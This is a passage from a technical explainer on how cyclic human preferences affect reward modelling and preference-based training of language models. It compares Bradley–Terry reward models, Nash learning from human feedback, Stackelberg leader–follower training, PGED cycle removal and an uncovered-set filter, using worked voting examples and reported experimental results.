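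The same proof applies, but the response that wins every label may not be the one that most people prefer. Suppose that, in the example of five people choosing colours, a different randomly chosen person labels each pair. Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%. So the reward model puts red first slightly more often than blue, although blue is the Condorcet winner.

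The paper's own example of current practice, InstructGPT, also doesn't fit the assumption well. OpenAI asked each labeler to rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives six to 36 pairs. If one person ranks the whole set, no cycle can arise, and the response that wins every comparison is that person's favourite. Other datasets, including the two that Zhang and colleagues examined, have several labels per pair.

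A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If annotators disagree in similar ways on similar prompts, the model will probably learn something close to the share of people on each side, even if each pair has only one label. It would then behave more like the Borda version. In the colour experiment, which is an extreme case, each label came from one person but the same three pairs kept recurring, and the reward model favoured red.

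Xiao and colleagues show that the one-label version can also violate unanimity. If there are only three labels, one each for A over B, B over C and C over A, all three responses get the same score, even though every label comparing A with B favours A. They recommend majority labels when developers can afford several annotators per pair, and describe the good behaviour of current practice as largely incidental.

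### When scores depend on features

The results so far assume that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Changing one response's score then changes the scores of others.

Suppose length is the only feature, and the score is θ times the number of words. In the Schrödinger's cat example, let C have 30 words, A 50, B 200 and D 210. A positive θ puts D first and a negative one puts C first, so A and B can never come first. Because the loss is convex, the best θ has the same sign as the sum, over the six majority labels, of the winner's length minus the loser's. That sum is +10, so D comes first. Training on the split votes gives the same result. Majority labels therefore no longer guarantee that the top response is in the uncovered set, and here all nine annotators rank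 the top response below B.

This example is a little unfair, because length alone can represent the rankings of only two of the nine annotators, those who put C first. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove a stronger result. They give each response a list of features and score it by a weighted sum, and they assume that some choice of weights reproduces each annotator's ranking. They then test two requirements:

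- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers x to y, x must score higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority results form a ranking that some choice of weights can produce, the scores must give that ranking.

Their theorem covers losses that penalise each disagreement with an annotator according to the difference in scores. The penalty must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex, and some score difference must receive a smaller penalty than a tie. Every such loss, including the Bradley–Terry loss, violates both requirements for some set of responses and annotators.

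The proof uses three responses with two features each, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and a near-copy of each. In a simplified version for the Bradley–Terry loss, two thirds of annotators rank the originals a, b, c, and one third rank them c, b, a. The weights that minimize the loss on these three are about 0.47 for the first feature and zero for the second.

We now add near-copies a′ and b′, with the first feature lower by ε, and c′ = (−ε, ε/2). The larger group ranks the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the smaller group ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. For each ranking, some choice of weights produces it. Everyone prefers c′ to c, but when ε is small, the copies barely change the best weights, and c′ scores about 0.47ε below c. The scores therefore violate Pareto optimality. They also violate pairwise majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking is the majority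 ranking.

The model ranks c and c′ against the annotators' unanimous preference because the two have nearly identical features. Ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the loss, and the change in weights needed to do it would worsen the fit on the other pairs.

Ge and colleagues show that majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. When scores must be weighted sums of features, no rule that uses only majority results can guarantee Pareto optimality. If scores are unconstrained, ranking by the number of majority wins is enough to guarantee it.

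Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, considers only the rankings that some choice of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on down the list. The rule satisfies both requirements. It also puts a response first if most annotators rank it first and some weighting of the features can put it there. Moving the winner up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose.

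In the length example, this rule would have to rank the responses C, A, B, D, because any ranking with D first would put D above B. C is at least in the uncovered set, but it has the fewest votes of the four. A better rule cannot make up for features that omit what annotators care about.

The rule is also a poor fit for ordinary training, which adjusts a model gradually to reduce a loss. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) therefore looks for guarantees that are compatible with training on a loss. Making the score more flexible isn't enough by itself. Both requirements can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, and Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks built from ReLU units, a standard component.

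It is unclear how often these failures happen in practice, since they all come from examples built to produce them. A weighted sum of thousands of features can usually fit any set of scores for the few responses to one prompt, but the restriction to a weighted sum matters because the same weights have to work for every prompt in the training data. Developers often train the features along with the weights, a case the weighted-sum theorem does not cover.

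Hollender and Kraiczy do find that, under suitable assumptions, weighted-sum scores satisfy Pareto optimality when the feature differences between compared responses are all the same size and point evenly in every direction. Requiring equal sizes rules out the trick with c and c′, whose difference is tiny. A developer could get closer to these conditions by choosing which pairs to send to annotators, but responses from one language model to the same prompt tend to differ in only a few ways.

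## How can cyclic preferences be used in training?

A reward model that gives each response one score must contradict at least one majority in a cycle. A developer can train toward something other than a score, or choose a majority to drop before training. The table compares four approaches, using the nine annotators' votes.

| Approach | What it keeps of the cycle | Result for the nine annotators |
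|---|---|---|
| Learn the winning set | Which responses belong to the set | A, B and C |
| Train on the preference itself | Every margin, turned into probabilities | A 56%, B 11%, C 33% |
| Commit and respond | The narrowest defeat, and a reply that beats each response | A, then C, then B or D |
| Remove the cycle first | A ranking that overrules at least one majority | A, B, D, C |

### Learning the winning set

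Training adjusts a model in small steps that reduce a loss. This doesn't work with the ordinary uncovered set, because the set changes only when a predicted share crosses 50%. In an April 2026 preprint, Alqithami proposed Soft Tournament Equilibrium, which replaces the set's yes-or-no tests with smooth formulas.

It begins with the majority results. If P(x ≻ y) is the share who prefer x to y, the smoothed result is

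D(x, y) = σ((P(x ≻ y) − 1/2) / τ),

where σ is the logistic function and a smaller τ gives a sharper result. With τ = 0.035, the value in the main experiments, a 6–3 win becomes 0.99 and a 5–4 win becomes 0.83.

The next step smooths covering. Response x fails to cover y if y beats some third response z that x does not beat. The strength of the best such counterexample is

v(x, y) = smax over z of D(y, z) · (1 − D(x, z)),

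where smax is a smooth version of the maximum. For r numbers a₁, …, aᵣ, it equals γ times the logarithm of the average of e^(aᵢ/γ), and γ is also 0.035. The degree to which x covers y is then

cov(x, y) = D(x, y) · (1 − v(x, y)).

Finally, each response y gets a membership score of one minus the smooth maximum of cov(x, y) over all rivals x. For the nine annotators, the scores are 0.99 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.81 for C and 0.04 for D. A cutoff of one half gives the correct set of A, B and C.

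The training loss has two parts:

loss = (error on pairwise results) + λ · (error on set membership).

The second part compares each membership score with a label of 1 for a response in the true set and 0 for one outside it. Because the formulas are smooth, training can use an error in membership to determine which predicted shares to change.

Alqithami proves that every score is within 3η + γ · log(n − 1) of its true value of 0 or 1, where n is the number of responses and η is the largest gap between a smoothed majority result and its 0-or-1 value. For the nine annotators' 5–4 vote, η is 0.17 and the bound is 0.55, slightly too large to guarantee that a cutoff of one half recovers the true values. A sharper version replaces 3η with 2η − η² and gives 0.35, which is small enough. The bound covers only the error from smoothing, not any error from treating nine people as representative of the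 public.

Smoothing can also put responses in the wrong order. Suppose X beats both Y and Z with 50.1% of the vote, and Y beats Z with 90%. X is the Condorcet winner, but at these settings it scores 0.53 and Y scores 0.77. Smooth formulas also don't make a small panel's result stable. If one of the nine annotators switched from C to A, B's score would drop from 0.85 to 0.19.

### Does learning the set work?

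Alqithami's main experiments used simulated votes and small neural networks, with no language model or reward model. The networks trained on examples with 12 options, and the experiments then tested whether they could find the uncovered set among 24 or more. The experiments compared them with networks that used a separate output to predict directly which options were in the set.

The new loss raised F1 by about 0.03 at both 24 and 48 options when both kinds of network trained for the same number of passes through the data and the same formulas turned their predictions into sets. But each training step with the new loss took about four times as long.

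A second experiment gave every system 220 seconds. For sets of 2 to 23 of the 24 options, the smoothed scores reached an F1 of 0.628, compared with 0.641 and 0.642 for two versions of the direct predictor. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, so this test found no advantage for the smoothed scores.

A third experiment, on fresh data with the same time limit, did find an improvement over the direct predictors. The networks still trained on the smoothed scores, but the final answer came from applying the ordinary uncovered set to the predicted majorities. F1 was 0.668, against 0.633 and 0.629 for the direct predictors, and the improvement appeared in all 12 collections of simulated data.

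That gain is modest, since keeping all 24 options would score 0.59 if the true set had ten members. The method recovered the exact set 1.16% of the time, compared with 2.0% and 2.5% for the direct predictors. With 48 options, it kept about 26 on average, while the true sets had about 13.

Results on recorded rankings are less favourable. Alqithami took 12 collections of rankings, three from elections and nine from sports, and tried to reconstruct each one's uncovered set from a quarter of its records. The smoothed scores had an F1 of 0.65. Drawing plausible majority results from the vote counts, as in the posterior method described earlier, had an F1 of 0.78 and found the exact set more than three times as often as the smoothed scores did.

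On the 36 sets of human preferences mentioned earlier, with a tenth of the records, the trained networks scored 0.875 and 0.881. The ordinary rule, applied to the raw counts, scored 0.900. Almost all of these sets have a single winner, so this is again a poor test of cycles, but the results give a developer who already has the votes no reason to train a network.

A trained model would be more useful for responses that nobody has compared. These experiments don't test that, because the networks received only vote counts as input, and no text.

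### Training on the preference itself

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Because it doesn't score responses separately, it can represent a cycle.

Training then becomes a game between two policies, where a policy is a language model's probabilities for each response. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a response from policy π is preferred to one from policy π′. The goal is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

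max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

For one prompt with a finite list of responses, this game is the one that defines the maximal lottery, so its ideal solution is that lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this also holds when some people are indifferent between responses, as long as they choose at random in those cases.

A language model can write too many different responses to list, so developers approximate the solution by self-play. The model and an opponent derived from it each write a response, the preference model compares the two, and training makes winning responses more likely.

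The choice of opponent matters when there is a cycle. If the model always answers A, the best reply is C. Once it always answers C, the best reply is B or D, and A beats both of those. A model trained only against its latest version could cycle through these answers indefinitely. Averaging over past versions is one remedy. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes another, Nash-MD-PG, in which the opponent draws each token from a blend of the current model and the original one.

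Like RLHF, practical versions of NLHF add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength τ, the solution satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

where π₀ is the original model. If all four responses start out equally likely and τ = 0.1, the nine annotators' solution is roughly A 50%, B 28%, C 16% and D 5%. D, which everyone ranks below B, is back, and B is now more likely than C. A smaller penalty brings the result closer to the lottery.

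Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the approach in the favourite-colour experiment described earlier, where standard RLHF chose red although blue was the Condorcet winner. A Gemma 2 2B model trained by self-play on the same labels chose blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. In the symmetrical cycle, it chose each colour about a third of the time, whereas the RLHF model always chose green.

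Small sampling errors can decide an RLHF model's answer in this cycle, but they would typically change each colour's probability in the maximal lottery by only about three percentage points. However, a choice among three words is weak evidence of how self-play would perform on long answers, where the preference model itself may be wrong.

### Does NLHF serve people better on average?

Halpern and colleagues report a comparison of the two methods that Paul Gölz and colleagues proved. It assumes that each annotator has a hidden satisfaction score between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers x to y with probability

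σ(η · (satisfaction with x − satisfaction with y)).

A large η means that annotators almost always choose the response they like more. Welfare is average satisfaction, and distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible welfare to the welfare the method achieves. Unlike the distortion discussed earlier, this version doesn't treat dissatisfaction as a distance.

Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, and for large η, the results are as follows.

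| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about η, and at most of order η² |
| NLHF | At most about η/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per annotator | At least about η/2 |

So no method that uses this information can guarantee much more than NLHF does. The guarantee is still weak. At η = 20, a distortion of η/2 would mean people might get only a tenth of the satisfaction they could have had.

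The problem is easier when annotators are less decisive (small η), because their votes carry some information about how strongly they feel. A slight preference produces a nearly even split, and a strong one produces a lopsided split. These splits look almost the same when η is large.

NLHF keeps its guarantee when training penalizes moving away from the original model, provided it is compared with policies that stay at least as close to that model. But these results describe the worst case over all possible preferences, and do not show that NLHF produces higher welfare on a typical prompt. They also measure only average satisfaction, so the trained policy could still be bad for a minority.

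### Allowing for errors in the preferences

NLHF treats the predicted shares as correct, so a small error on one close pair can change its solution completely, as shown earlier for the maximal lottery. Ahmed and colleagues address this in their October 2026 paper by letting the opponent also change the shares.

The size of each change is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the opponent's changes across all pairs cannot total more than ρ. Turning C's 5–4 lead over A into a tie uses 0.006 of this limit. Doing the same to A's 6–3 lead over B uses 0.059, and to B's 7–2 lead over C, 0.185. When ρ is small, the opponent can therefore undo a narrow result but not a clear one. The robust lotteries described earlier protect against a changing mix of groups, while this method can also protect against estimation error.

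Solving the game exactly is hard, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with four sets of variables: the policy, its opponent, the altered shares, and a penalty on large alterations. They prove that the average of the policies found during training approaches the best robust policy, up to a small fixed error. The proof covers a finite list of responses, and language-model training uses a rougher version of the method.

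The most relevant test used 60 simulated prompts, each with three responses in a cycle. In each cycle, one majority was between 51.5% and 54%, and the other two were between 75% and 90%. With a budget of 0.2, robust training raised the worst-case value on every prompt and closed 96% of the gap between ordinary Nash training and the best possible result. But more cautious policies, trained for a budget of 0.4, did not beat ordinary Nash training on any prompt when the opponent's actual budget was only 0.05.

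Another test used eight continuations for each of 8,000 film-review prompts, with three simulated groups that preferred detailed, concise or balanced writing. When the researchers varied the mix of groups, the robust policy beat the ordinary one in 77% to 99% of cases, depending on the settings. A case counted as a win even if the robust policy's lead was tiny.

In a summarisation test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, three other language models acting as judges preferred the robust policy's summaries 58% to 73% of the time in five of six comparisons, and 49% of the time in the sixth. Only 1.4% of the triples in the preference model used for training were cyclic, so the test provides evidence about robustness to a new judge but hardly any about cycles. Ahmed and colleagues say that the experiments do not verify the guarantees.

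### One policy commits, another responds

A maximal lottery relies on unpredictability to avoid being beaten. Pásztor and colleagues drop this requirement in Stackelberg learning from human feedback, which trains two policies, the Leader and the Follower. The Leader writes a response, and the Follower reads it and writes another that people should prefer. Training rewards the Follower for winning and the Leader for being hard to beat.

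Because the Follower sees the actual response, the Leader gains nothing by randomising. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the Leader's best choice is the minimax winner, the response whose worst defeat is smallest. For the nine annotators, that is A. The Follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with either B or D, since both beat C by 7–2. The Follower's goal doesn't favour B over D, even though all nine annotators prefer B.

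Pásztor and colleagues see the main benefit of using a Leader and Follower when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. In a symmetrical three-way cycle, a user who draws repeatedly from the maximal lottery has a 56% chance of seeing their favourite answer within two tries and a 70% chance within three. With a Leader and Follower, the chances are 67% and 100%, because the Follower moves to the next answer in the cycle instead of repeating an earlier one.

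The nine annotators show a similar gain. If the Follower responds to C with B, the sequence A, C, B gives all nine their favourite within three tries, while three draws from the lottery would do so for only 66% of them on average. But a program that showed A, B and C in any order without repeats would also reach everyone in three tries. A reply that most people prefer can also be worse for the person asking. Four of the nine annotators rank A first and C last, so the step from A to C takes them from their favourite answer to their least favourite.

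Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, using a preference model based on human ratings in HelpSteer2. They then used the same preference model to estimate how often people would prefer each method's responses. The experiments compared the general quality of responses and did not separately test how the methods handle cycles.

| Compared with | Leader | Follower |
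|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73% | 80% |
| RLHF baseline | 61% | 66% |
| Nash baseline | 50% | 59% |
| Leader | – | 61% |

The Leader tied with the Nash baseline. The Follower did better, but it revises a draft, so it uses two generations where the baselines use one. In a fairer comparison, every model revised existing drafts. The trained Follower's revisions beat the Nash baseline's drafts 60% of the time, while the Nash model's revisions of the same drafts beat them only 49% of the time. Training a model to revise seems to help, at least as measured by this preference model.

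A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used feedback from another language model. GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for response length. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Model | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
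| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

Direct preference optimisation is a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Here it started from the same model but learned from stronger models' responses and feedback, so differences in the results may not come from the training method alone. It did worse than both the Leader and the Follower on the adjusted win rate but better than both on the other two measures. The Follower's revisions followed instructions less reliably than the Leader's drafts. No human judged the outputs in either experiment.

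### Removing cycles before training

The remaining approach is to treat cycles as mistakes and remove them. Hu and colleagues developed Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED) for language models that act as judges, which often produce cyclic preferences. PGED adds up several judges' votes on each pair, then removes all cycles by deleting votes with the smallest possible total weight. The votes that are left give a ranking, and the developer can train on the top response.

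If each of the nine annotators counts as a separate judge, the ranking A, B, D, C contradicts the fewest individual judgments, 15 of 54. The only majority preference it contradicts is C over A.

Finding the best deletions is NP-hard, so PGED uses a shortcut. After setting aside any response that wins or loses every vote, it repeatedly picks the response with the largest surplus of votes won over votes lost and places it next in the order. With the nine annotators, it starts with B, whose surplus is 11 against A's five, and B stays on top, so the result is again the Borda winner. When all judges vote on all pairs, the first response placed at the top of the order is always a Borda winner, so the shortcut can reproduce the behaviour of a standard reward model.

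Hu and colleagues also prove that their approach can recover the true order. They assume that a true order exists, that each judge gets each true preference right more than half the time, and that the judges' errors are independent. The chance of failure then falls exponentially as the number of judges grows. Language models trained on similar data may share biases, in which case adding more of them helps less.

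In the main test, Qwen2-72B wrote ten responses to each question, and three much smaller models judged them. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

| Method of choosing a response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge | 53.1 |
| Majority vote of the three small models | 53.7 |
| Three small models' votes combined, cycles left in | 54.9 |
| Three small models' votes combined, cycles removed | 57.0 |

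Removing cycles raised scores by about two points over combining the votes alone. Most of these benchmarks consist of programming, mathematics or research questions with checkable answers, so treating a cycle as error is reasonable there. On AlpacaEval, which depends more on taste, a Bradley–Terry ranking from Qwen2-72B's judgments nearly matched PGED, scoring 32.91 to PGED's 32.95.

Hu and colleagues also used PGED to choose training data. A model generated eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and they trained Llama-2-7B on the response PGED selected for each prompt. This gave higher win rates than training on randomly chosen responses in all four evaluations, by between two and eight percentage points. But training on the longest response to each prompt gave win rates that came within four points of PGED's in every evaluation.

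Deleting a cycle does more harm if it reflects the annotators' real preferences. In the Schrödinger's cat example, PGED would discard the majority preference for the technical answer over the short one and leave no record of it in the training data. Before using PGED on human votes, a developer would need some evidence that the annotators are judging the same thing and disagree only by mistake.

### A filter based on the uncovered set

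The uncovered set could also serve as a filter, without a new loss or a game between policies. This is a proposal, not an established method. For each prompt, the developer would:

1. Collect several responses and have the same odd number of annotators judge every pair.
2. Find the majority winner of each pair and drop every covered response.
3. Choose among the remaining responses by score, or mix them with a maximal lottery.
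4. Train the language model toward the chosen response or mixture.

With the nine annotators, the filter drops D. A and B then have equal Borda scores, as shown earlier, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the remaining three responses gives A and B the same score, about 0.45 above C's. The developer still needs a way to break the tie. A maximal lottery gives the same probabilities as before.

The developer should keep the comparisons that involve D. They are the evidence that a clumsy layout makes an answer worse, and a preference model trained without them might not learn this. The filter is safer for choosing what the language model imitates than for cleaning the preference model's training data.

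Labeling every pair takes many judgments. Four responses form six pairs, so five annotators would make 30 judgments per prompt, and eight responses would take 140. For 10,000 prompts, that is 300,000 or 1.4 million judgments, compared with 10,000 for one label on one pair per prompt. Asking each annotator to rank all the responses would reduce the work and guarantee that each annotator's answers are consistent.

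Even then, a filter that relies on five annotators will sometimes drop a good response by accident. If 60% of the public prefers x to y, a random panel of five will get the majority wrong 32% of the time. The stricter test described earlier, which drops a response only if the votes establish that it is covered, avoids most of these mistakes, but with nine labels per pair it did not exclude even D.

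Responses outside the list are a harder problem, because the filter only applies to a list that somebody has already judged. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model trained on preferences has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and new people. A new response could cover one that the filter kept, or make the filter keep one that it had dropped, as E did with D in the five-response example.

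To filter new responses, the developer would have to predict the majority result for every pair. An ordinary reward model isn't useful for this because its scores always rank the responses. Unless there is a tie, the highest-scoring response beats all the others and is the only one in the uncovered set. The developer would need a preference model that compares responses directly, like the one in NLHF, and that model's errors would carry over into the set. In Alqithami's simulations with 24 options, networks trained only to predict pairwise results recovered the exact uncovered set in 1.45% of the cases where the set contained more than one option but not all of them.

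The filter therefore looks most practical for a short list of responses to an important prompt, where a developer can afford a proper panel of annotators. If it were used more widely, it would depend on predicted majorities, and a wrong prediction on one close pair can change which responses it keeps.
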